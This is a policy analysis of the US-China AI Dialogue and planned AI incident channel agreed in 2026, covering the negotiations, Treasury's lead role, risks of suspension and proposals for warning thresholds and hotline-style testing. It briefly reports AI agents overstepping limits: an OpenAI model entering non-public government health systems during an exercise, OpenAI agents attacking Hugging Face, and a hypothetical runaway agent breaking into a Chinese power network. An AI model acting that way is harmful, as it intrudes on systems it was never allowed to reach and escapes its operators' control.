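Trump and Xi agreed to start intergovernmental AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the decision, but the White House gave it less prominence, if it mentioned it at all. The Telegraph India's account of the White House fact sheet, *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal*, lists aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths, but nothing on AI. Two months later, the governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

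Officials in both countries had become more worried about AI since April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told the audience of Chow's newspaper that talks would also let Americans learn where China was going with AI and where it was failing.

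She made the case at an Asia Society event in San Francisco, which the paper covered. American attachés have long defended military exchanges on the same grounds. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that Chinese officials, for their part, doubted whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

Accounts differed on when the first meeting would take place. Reuters' sources expected Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead talks in mid-September, but a White House official said no AI meeting was planned for then, according to GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*.

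### An AI exchange inside the trade talks

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent said afterwards that they had focused on trade and AI (Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)).

The official Chinese statement came four days later. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted He Yadong, a Commerce Ministry spokesman, as saying the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. The meeting took place during the eighth round of those consultations, held from 20 to 23 September in New York and Washington. It was the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism and the first of Trump's second term, but the two sides had held earlier AI talks in Geneva. The spokesman did not say what the officials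 had discussed about AI.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. They had not yet agreed what the line was for. Bessent wanted to discuss protocols next, so that both governments could agree on the leading dangers. He named uncontrollable AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and non-state groups such as hackers. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

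### Two texts from one summit

Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington later that week. The American version is in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version is in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
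|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The leaders agreed "on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

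The texts are so alike that officials probably negotiated the wording together, but they use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Chinese accounts of the next summit still called the technology AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but Trump applies his term to AI in general, so the two names seem to mean the same thing.

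In the two passages, the governments agreed only to exchange views and create a channel, not to report any particular incident, answer a message or share technical information. Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list that subject.

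The two governments also disagree about how the AI Dialogue fits into their wider relationship. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said on 28 September that the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance. He called talks with Washington integral to a constructive relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. For Washington, then, the AI Dialogue is a narrow arrangement for handling risks. Guo's wording ties it to the health of the whole relationship, which would give Beijing a ready explanation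 if it ever wanted to end the talks.

### What the channel lacks

The two governments have published rules for the defence telephone link, but nothing comparable for the AI incident channel. After the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody outside the two governments knows which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes, public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

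Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan for AFP, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI, or a market crash. These would need different people on the line, since a central banker who could explain a crash would be little help with a hacked power grid.

Two accidents at the American company OpenAI show what the channel would have to handle. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

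Suppose that such an agent broke into a Chinese ministry's computers instead. OpenAI would first have to notice, and in the Hugging Face case it took about a week to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. It would then have to tell the American government, where officials would decide whether the break-in was serious enough to report to a Chinese counterpart. That counterpart would need the authority to act on the message, and Chinese leaders would have to judge whether the Americans were telling the truth. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

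A warning can also be embarrassing, because it may mean admitting that a national company has lost control of its product, and technical proof of an accident could reveal how the system works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that the two sides might start by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. Samm Sacks of New America, another American think tank, hoped they would go further and monitor incidents jointly, though she too expected modest results.

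American officials may also be too quick to blame China. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), although in September he had held OpenAI's managers responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The channel is meant for moments when one government must decide whether the other has attacked it. If American officials always assumed China was responsible, they would find its reassurances harder to believe.

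### Why the Treasury is in charge

Treasury Secretary Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That is probably why he runs the AI talks, which White House and State Department technology officials led in 2024. His usual Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, also handles the trade negotiations.

This has advantages. The two men already meet regularly, and Bessent has direct access to Trump. Beijing has also tended to protect economic talks with the United States, as it did in 1999 and 2022.

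The drawback is that the officials responsible for AI safety are also fighting over the chips that AI needs, and they will handle that dispute if the trade truce collapses. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access by Chinese companies to advanced chips and servers. The Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Mint. China's Commerce Ministry, which had announced the first AI exchange in September, threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

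Putting the subjects together also makes it easier to trade one for the other. Beijing could ask for looser chip controls in return for cooperation on AI incidents, or Washington could offer them. Neither is known to have done so.

However, AI's place in the trade talks is not settled. The new trade council, which Washington calls the Board of Trade, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The Chinese Commerce Ministry listed tariffs and agriculture among the topics but not AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*. The Foreign Ministry, rather than the Commerce Ministry, published the Chinese text on the AI Dialogue. The dialogue may become a separate body that shares only its leaders with the trade talks, or the Foreign Ministry may take over the Chinese side, as it did in Geneva.

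### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and always keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times (2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved.

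These are three different rules. The first would cover every military decision an AI system makes, including a drone's choice of target. A general could satisfy the last by approving an offensive and letting machines choose the targets. The difference matters because both armed forces are pursuing military AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Voice of America that the PLA wanted to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents.

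According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both presidents had publicly affirmed it. The Shenzhen understanding may be much broader, but its details come from one American official's account. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with that account but does not mention the armed forces.

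Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. He might accept a private arrangement with Xi while opposing international rules.

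### Did the November exchange take place?

The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is less clear whether officials held a separate session of the AI Dialogue. In September Bessent had promised that senior officials would meet there to discuss AI dangers and communications protocols. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for such a meeting, and the main accounts of the summit do not describe one. Officials may have met without publicity, since Bessent travelled with Trump. Both governments may instead have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, which is how The Korea Times had interpreted the White House's promise in September.

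The incident channel seems more clearly unfinished. On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on United States-China Relations that the two countries "are establishing" a direct link for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The reports from Shenzhen mention no opening date, test message or named office. The two governments have agreed to have a channel but have not shown that either could use it.

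Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has published an AI agenda for their meeting. A wider G20 agreement looks unlikely because the United States, the host, has asked the group not to govern AI. The two presidents could still use their meeting to name the offices at each end of the incident channel or to agree on what it should cover.

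## Would an AI channel survive the next crisis?

The AI Dialogue and the AI incident channel could fail in different ways. Beijing could suspend the AI Dialogue or stop offering meeting dates. The incident channel would fail if nobody read or answered warnings sent through it, even if both governments insisted it was open.

Judging by past cases, Beijing would probably continue the AI Dialogue after an ordinary arms sale to Taiwan, but might well suspend it after another visit there like Nancy Pelosi's. Beijing would have little reason to abolish the incident channel, but Washington could not count on a quick reply through it.

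The AI Dialogue has barely started. In November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two governments had confirmed another round for 27 November and were preparing it within their trade consultations. Neither government is known to have said whether the round took place. If it didn't, the reason could be reluctance on either side or only a scheduling problem.

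### Why Beijing might cut them

Beijing has halted even talks meant to prevent accidents. It cancelled the maritime safety meetings and the defence policy talks in 2022, and suspended arms control consultations in 2024. Either it accepted a higher risk of accidents or it thought the talks did little to reduce that risk. Chinese officials could judge AI talks the same way, and they would lose little by giving up a new dialogue with few results.

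Beijing has been more careful with the maritime talks since then. The two militaries have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. They kept meeting after the record arms package of December 2025. The latest annual meeting began on 18 November 2026, two days after Washington tightened its chip controls, and the officers agreed on topics for 2027. But neither dispute angered Beijing as much as Pelosi's visit, so nobody knows whether the talks would survive a comparable crisis.

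A second worry is that Beijing decides what to cut based on what Washington wants. Shattuck thinks this puts the AI talks at "immense risk", because he counts AI, along with a trade deal, among the Trump administration's priorities with China. He adds that no other country could replace China in talks about Chinese AI. By contrast, when China cancelled an order of Czech pianos over Prague's ties with Taiwan, the pianos could be sold to another buyer.

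Since Shattuck wrote in August 2026, Trump has shown only moderate interest in the talks. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve the discussions. If Trump approves of the talks because he feels secure, he needs them less than Joe Biden needed China's help against fentanyl, so Beijing would gain little leverage over him by suspending them.

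The unanswered calls of 2022 and 2023 are the most troubling precedent for the incident channel. Those calls went to the PLA. An AI warning would probably go to civilians, but they may not respond much faster. China's Foreign Ministry did not take the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours after the 2001 collision. Chinese officials have been quicker to make contact when they needed something, such as an evacuation route out of Khartoum in 2023. The channel is therefore more likely to work when China has a question than when the United States does.

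### Why they might last

The best protection for the AI Dialogue is its place in the trade talks, since Beijing has usually kept economic talks going during disputes over Taiwan. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, when the new dialogue would first meet. She told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). So the Foreign Ministry, which announced the cuts of 2022 and 2024, apparently does not run the AI talks. But in 2022 it announced the cancellation of military talks that it did not run either.

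The arrangement also depends on peaceful trade relations. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. VOA reported in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman responded by asking for a return to "dialogue and consultations" and reserved the right to retaliate. If the two sides let the trade truce lapse in January, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng may stop meeting, and the AI Dialogue could end without anyone deciding to end it. Beijing has interrupted economic talks before, with the United States in 1999 and with Australia in 2021.

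Keeping the AI channels outside the Pentagon offers less protection. In 2022 Beijing stopped cooperation with American climate diplomats, police officers and immigration officials, even though they all worked outside the Pentagon. A civilian channel does avoid one objection. Some Chinese officers worry that safety talks encourage American patrols, but a warning about runaway software would not help a patrol.

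Trump and Xi have both endorsed the AI agreement. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport on 18 November, the first time he had welcomed a foreign leader at an airport since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The next day Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Suspending the AI Dialogue soon afterwards would embarrass them both.

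Trump's remark also points to a weakness, since he has two years left in office and his successor may not get on with Xi. Taiwan, the usual source of trouble, also remained an issue despite the warmth in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump there to do "the right thing" over Taiwan and avoid "great turbulence", according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026). The more Trump values the relationship, the more Beijing could gain by threatening to withdraw from part of it.

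China also has its own worries about AI, which Xi raised with Trump in Shenzhen. But in 2022 it cut off talks on climate change and collisions at sea, though it had reasons to worry about both. It can also discuss AI rules at the United Nations, its preferred main forum.

If an American AI agent were operating in a Chinese company's computers, the United Nations could not tell the company what the agent was doing. Only the American developer or the US government might know. China's interest in AI safety therefore gives it a better reason to keep the incident channel than to keep the AI Dialogue.

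### Washington could cut first

American officials have dropped contacts too. For example, they halted them in 1989, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip in 2023. The Geneva AI channel disappeared after a change of administration in Washington. The new one depends heavily on Bessent, so if he left office, it could disappear the same way, without any announcement.

Bessent also wants to limit what China can buy. In November he complained that the US Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Head Topics. If Beijing refused to discuss AI safety while he was tightening chip controls, he might decide the talks were not worthwhile.

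A scandal that month mildly tested American patience. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing called the spying allegations baseless. Two observers told AFP that the scandal need not derail the talks, and the presidents met as planned. Bessent said afterwards that the matter had not come up. But the House Intelligence Committee was preparing at the time to question Nvidia about alleged chip smuggling, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang's Beijing pivot* (2026).

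The theft of an American model or a damaging attack traced to China would be harder to ignore. Chinese pressure on Taiwan could also turn Trump against the talks. China's coastguard now operates regularly off the island's east coast, and Shattuck thinks Trump could "lash out" with tariffs if he felt Beijing was testing him. Trump could easily stop the AI Dialogue at the same time.

### An arms sale and then an intrusion

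Suppose Trump approves the $14 billion arms package in early 2027, when no summit is close, and his administration notifies Congress. A week later, an AI agent gets into the network of a Chinese power operator, and nobody knows who sent it.

Beijing would protest on the day of the notification. It would probably then put off some defence meetings, as it has after most large sales, and it might announce a formal suspension because the package is the biggest ever. The AI Dialogue is less exposed, since Beijing is not known to have cut off an economic dialogue with Washington over an arms sale. But Beijing did suspend a specialised dialogue between diplomats in July 2024, so it could suspend the AI Dialogue too. Most likely, the next round of the AI Dialogue would be postponed, with no new date set for some months.

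Seven days later, engineers at the power operator notice a program trying one login after another, much faster than a person could. They cut off the affected machines and report the break-in. The program may be an agent that an American company lost control of during a test, an American or Chinese model run by a criminal group, or a program from a Chinese developer. Chinese officials would also have to consider an American military operation, which would seem more likely after the arms sale than it would have a week earlier.

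The US government might have nothing to tell Chinese officials, because it may not know that an American AI agent is missing until a company comes forward. Chinese officials would have to ask. They would badly want the answer, but asking would mean admitting that an intruder had entered the power network of a company they are supposed to protect.

If an American company instead spots the problem first and the Treasury sends a warning, the Chinese official on duty may have no authority to reply. His superiors could take hours to agree on what happened, as Chinese officials did in 2001.

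A warning can be useful even if nobody answers it. If the Americans list the accounts and internet addresses that the agent is using, Chinese engineers can block it without anyone in Beijing replying. It is harder to assure Chinese leaders that the break-in was an accident, because they would have to believe the government that had just announced the arms sale. The channel could therefore limit the technical damage without reducing the political suspicion.

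The two sides would then need to examine the incident together. If Beijing had already put off the next round of the AI Dialogue, officials would have no obvious forum for this, but they could hold a special meeting, as they did within three weeks of the 2001 collision.

The outlook is worse if Beijing answers the arms sale with a general freeze on the scale of 2022. If civilian officials then ignored American messages as the PLA ignored American calls, the warning might go unread. Even in 2022, though, Beijing kept its embassy in Washington open and kept talking to American diplomats. An ambassador could deliver the technical details by hand, but more slowly than the agent could move.

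### Other triggers

A fatal collision between ships or aircraft would probably hurt the incident channel more than the AI Dialogue. While the leaders decided what to say about the dead, lower officials would avoid committing themselves on anything. But in 2001, Powell and his Chinese counterpart kept exchanging letters about Iraq during the standoff, so AI officials might also keep planning their next meeting.

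If one of the vessels were a self-steering drone, it would be unclear which channel to use. The two presidents agreed in September to create the AI incident channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has said which channel should carry news of an accident with a military drone. Having two channels could be worse than having one if the officials on each assumed that the other was handling the accident.

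A visit to Taiwan by a new House speaker would be the greatest danger to the AI Dialogue. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Trump would have little influence over the speaker's travel. Beijing might still retaliate against his priorities, as it punished Biden for a visit that he could not forbid. The climate talks that Beijing suspended in 2022 resembled the AI Dialogue in that civilians ran them, the president cared about the subject, and China had an interest in the outcome. The talks resumed after about three months, partly because a UN conference and a meeting between the presidents gave both sides an occasion to restart them. Without a similar occasion, the AI Dialogue could stay suspended for longer.

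Beijing has mostly answered chip controls with trade measures. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, materials used in semiconductors and weapons. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of the trade truce.

A more recent example is the chip rule of 16 November 2026, which requires licences to ship advanced American AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres there. Beijing said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, but it went ahead with the summit and the maritime talks that week. A joint working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio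 agrícola*. China then extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months.

On 30 November, Beijing announced export controls on certain walking and wheeled robots and their software, effective from 29 December. Restrictions on some AI and biotechnology products were to follow, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site. If these controls responded to the chip rule, Beijing restricted technology trade rather than suspending talks. The only possible exception is the AI Dialogue, because the outcome of the round planned for 27 November is unknown.

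Beijing had special reasons for restraint that month. According to The Straits Times, Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said Chinese officials attributed the latest curbs to divisions in the Trump administration and wanted to preserve their relationship with the president. They may be less patient with a later rule that Trump publicly backs. Analysts consulted for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also named the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington among the tests ahead.

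### Why the cases cannot give a probability

Between 2008 and 2025, Beijing cut or withheld some contact after six arms sales, or groups of sales, to Taiwan. In three of the six cases it suspended a dialogue or a set of exchanges. In the others it postponed meetings, declined one or held back an invitation. These cases include only sales after which Beijing cut or withheld contact, so they don't show that an arms sale carries a 50 percent chance of a suspension.

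With only six cases, that figure is almost useless. Even if the cases had been independent and had occurred under identical conditions, the standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 12 to 88 percent. Beijing is not known to have cut an economic dialogue in any of the six, but the same method gives a range of zero to about 46 percent for the true risk.

The cases were also neither independent nor identical. The 2010 suspension came soon after the 2008 one, which officers on both sides remembered. Hu Jintao led China during both, and Xi leads it now. The count of six also leaves out sales that Beijing only protested, such as all those from Trump's first term, and adding them would lower the rate.

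Nobody is known to have used the AI incident channel, so it has no record to judge by. An analyst can use the record of the defence telephone link, the trade talks or the presidential hotline instead, but each gives a different answer. These cases support comparisons, such as that a House speaker's visit to Taiwan threatens the AI Dialogue more than a chip export rule does, but any percentage would mostly reflect which cases the analyst chose to count.

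### Making the channel harder to cut

Some proposals would make the channel harder to suspend, and others would make a reply more likely while it is open. Neither government has said which of these, if any, the two are discussing.

Researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that China and the United States lack shared criteria for when to warn each other about an incident, according to EconoTimes. Washington and Moscow wrote such a rule for nuclear accidents in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

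The word "unexplained" would be especially useful for AI, because a government that had to establish who launched an agent before sending a warning would often send it too late. The threshold for a warning could instead depend on what the agent is doing, such as operating without permission inside a power, hospital or banking network. It would have to exclude routine break-ins at companies, or officials would soon stop reading the warnings.

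Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. He wants governments to do that "homework" first. The AI Dialogue would be a good place for the two governments to work through such scenarios, and doing so would help officials choose thresholds. Written rules would make it obvious when one side had failed to send a warning or answer one, but they would not force anyone to reply. The US-China defence link has had detailed rules since 2015, and the PLA has still refused calls on it.

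Both governments could authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm that a message has arrived, ask for technical details, and say that an investigation has begun. A full answer may require decisions by China's top leaders, which no duty officer will get the power to make, but even a bare acknowledgement would let the sender know that the warning had not got lost.

The United States and the Soviet Union took this approach with the nuclear risk reduction centres they agreed to create in 1987. The American centre, in the State Department, is staffed day and night. The centres mostly exchange routine notices under arms control agreements, which staff can send without leaders approving each one. An AI centre could handle reports of minor incidents the same way. Pre-approved replies would help because Chinese decision-making is slow in the first hours of a crisis, but they would not help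 if Beijing ordered its officials to stay silent.

American and Soviet operators tested the Washington–Moscow hotline every hour by sending each other harmless texts. Regular tests show that the equipment works and that someone is at the other end. They also make silence easier to interpret. If a Chinese officer had answered every daily test on an AI channel for a year, a missing reply during a crisis would almost certainly mean a decision not to reply or a serious fault.

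The hotline carried written messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate them and consult. Text would suit an AI channel for the same reason, and engineers can copy an internet address more reliably from a message than from a phone call. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue more broadly in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Their employer, the Institute for Security and Technology, is working on a global communications system that could withstand disruption. An AI channel would need something similar, because an attack on a power network could also take down ordinary phone and internet connections.

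A drawback of daily tests is that they would give Beijing one more thing to stop in protest. Stopping them would carry little risk, because a missed test endangers nobody by itself.

The two governments announced the AI Dialogue and the incident channel together, and Bessent currently speaks for both initiatives. If Beijing suspended the AI Dialogue, officials might assume that the channel had closed too. Giving the channel its own written agreement and staff would make clear that the two are separate.

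The Cold War record is encouraging. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when relations with Washington were at their worst in years. Eight months later, the two governments agreed to add a fax link to their hotline, partly because the line was useful to both and didn't commit them to anything in the missile talks. Similarly, maintaining the presidential hotline between Washington and Beijing has never obliged either leader to hold a summit.

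An AI channel separated from the trade talks and run by a small technical office would lose Bessent's access to Trump and the protection the talks provide. The two governments could keep Bessent and He in charge of the AI Dialogue while other officials handle the daily messages, with a rule for referring serious incidents to the two men.

Shattuck wants Beijing to separate Taiwan from the rest of its relationship with the United States. He also wants the two governments to agree on a framework that rules out suspending important talks in retaliation. He admits that Beijing may fear looking weak if it shows any flexibility on Taiwan. He thinks changing its mind might take a real crisis or pressure from other countries that fear the dangers of AI.

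His historical examples show how hard it is to obtain such a promise. Richard Nixon threatened to cancel a summit with Moscow to make it reduce its support for North Vietnam. Mikhail Gorbachev later separated a treaty on medium-range missiles from a larger arms control package, and in 1994 Bill Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on human rights. Gorbachev and Clinton separated the issues when they wanted an agreement or a relationship more than leverage, not to keep an earlier promise.

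A narrower exemption might be possible. The two governments could agree to keep the AI incident channel open "in all circumstances", without mentioning Taiwan or exempting the AI Dialogue. Beijing could still suspend meetings to show its anger, and it would lose nothing it is known to want. The agreement would also commit Washington to keeping the channel open in a dispute over a stolen model or a balloon. It could go into the action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

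Nobody could enforce an explicit promise by Xi to keep an AI channel open. When Beijing cancelled the maritime safety meetings in 2022, the Pentagon could only call that a violation. But a promise by Xi would be more awkward to break, particularly for Chinese officials, who would be breaking it on his behalf if they ignored a message. It would help if an official was unsure whether he was allowed to answer, but much less if a leader had decided that he should not.
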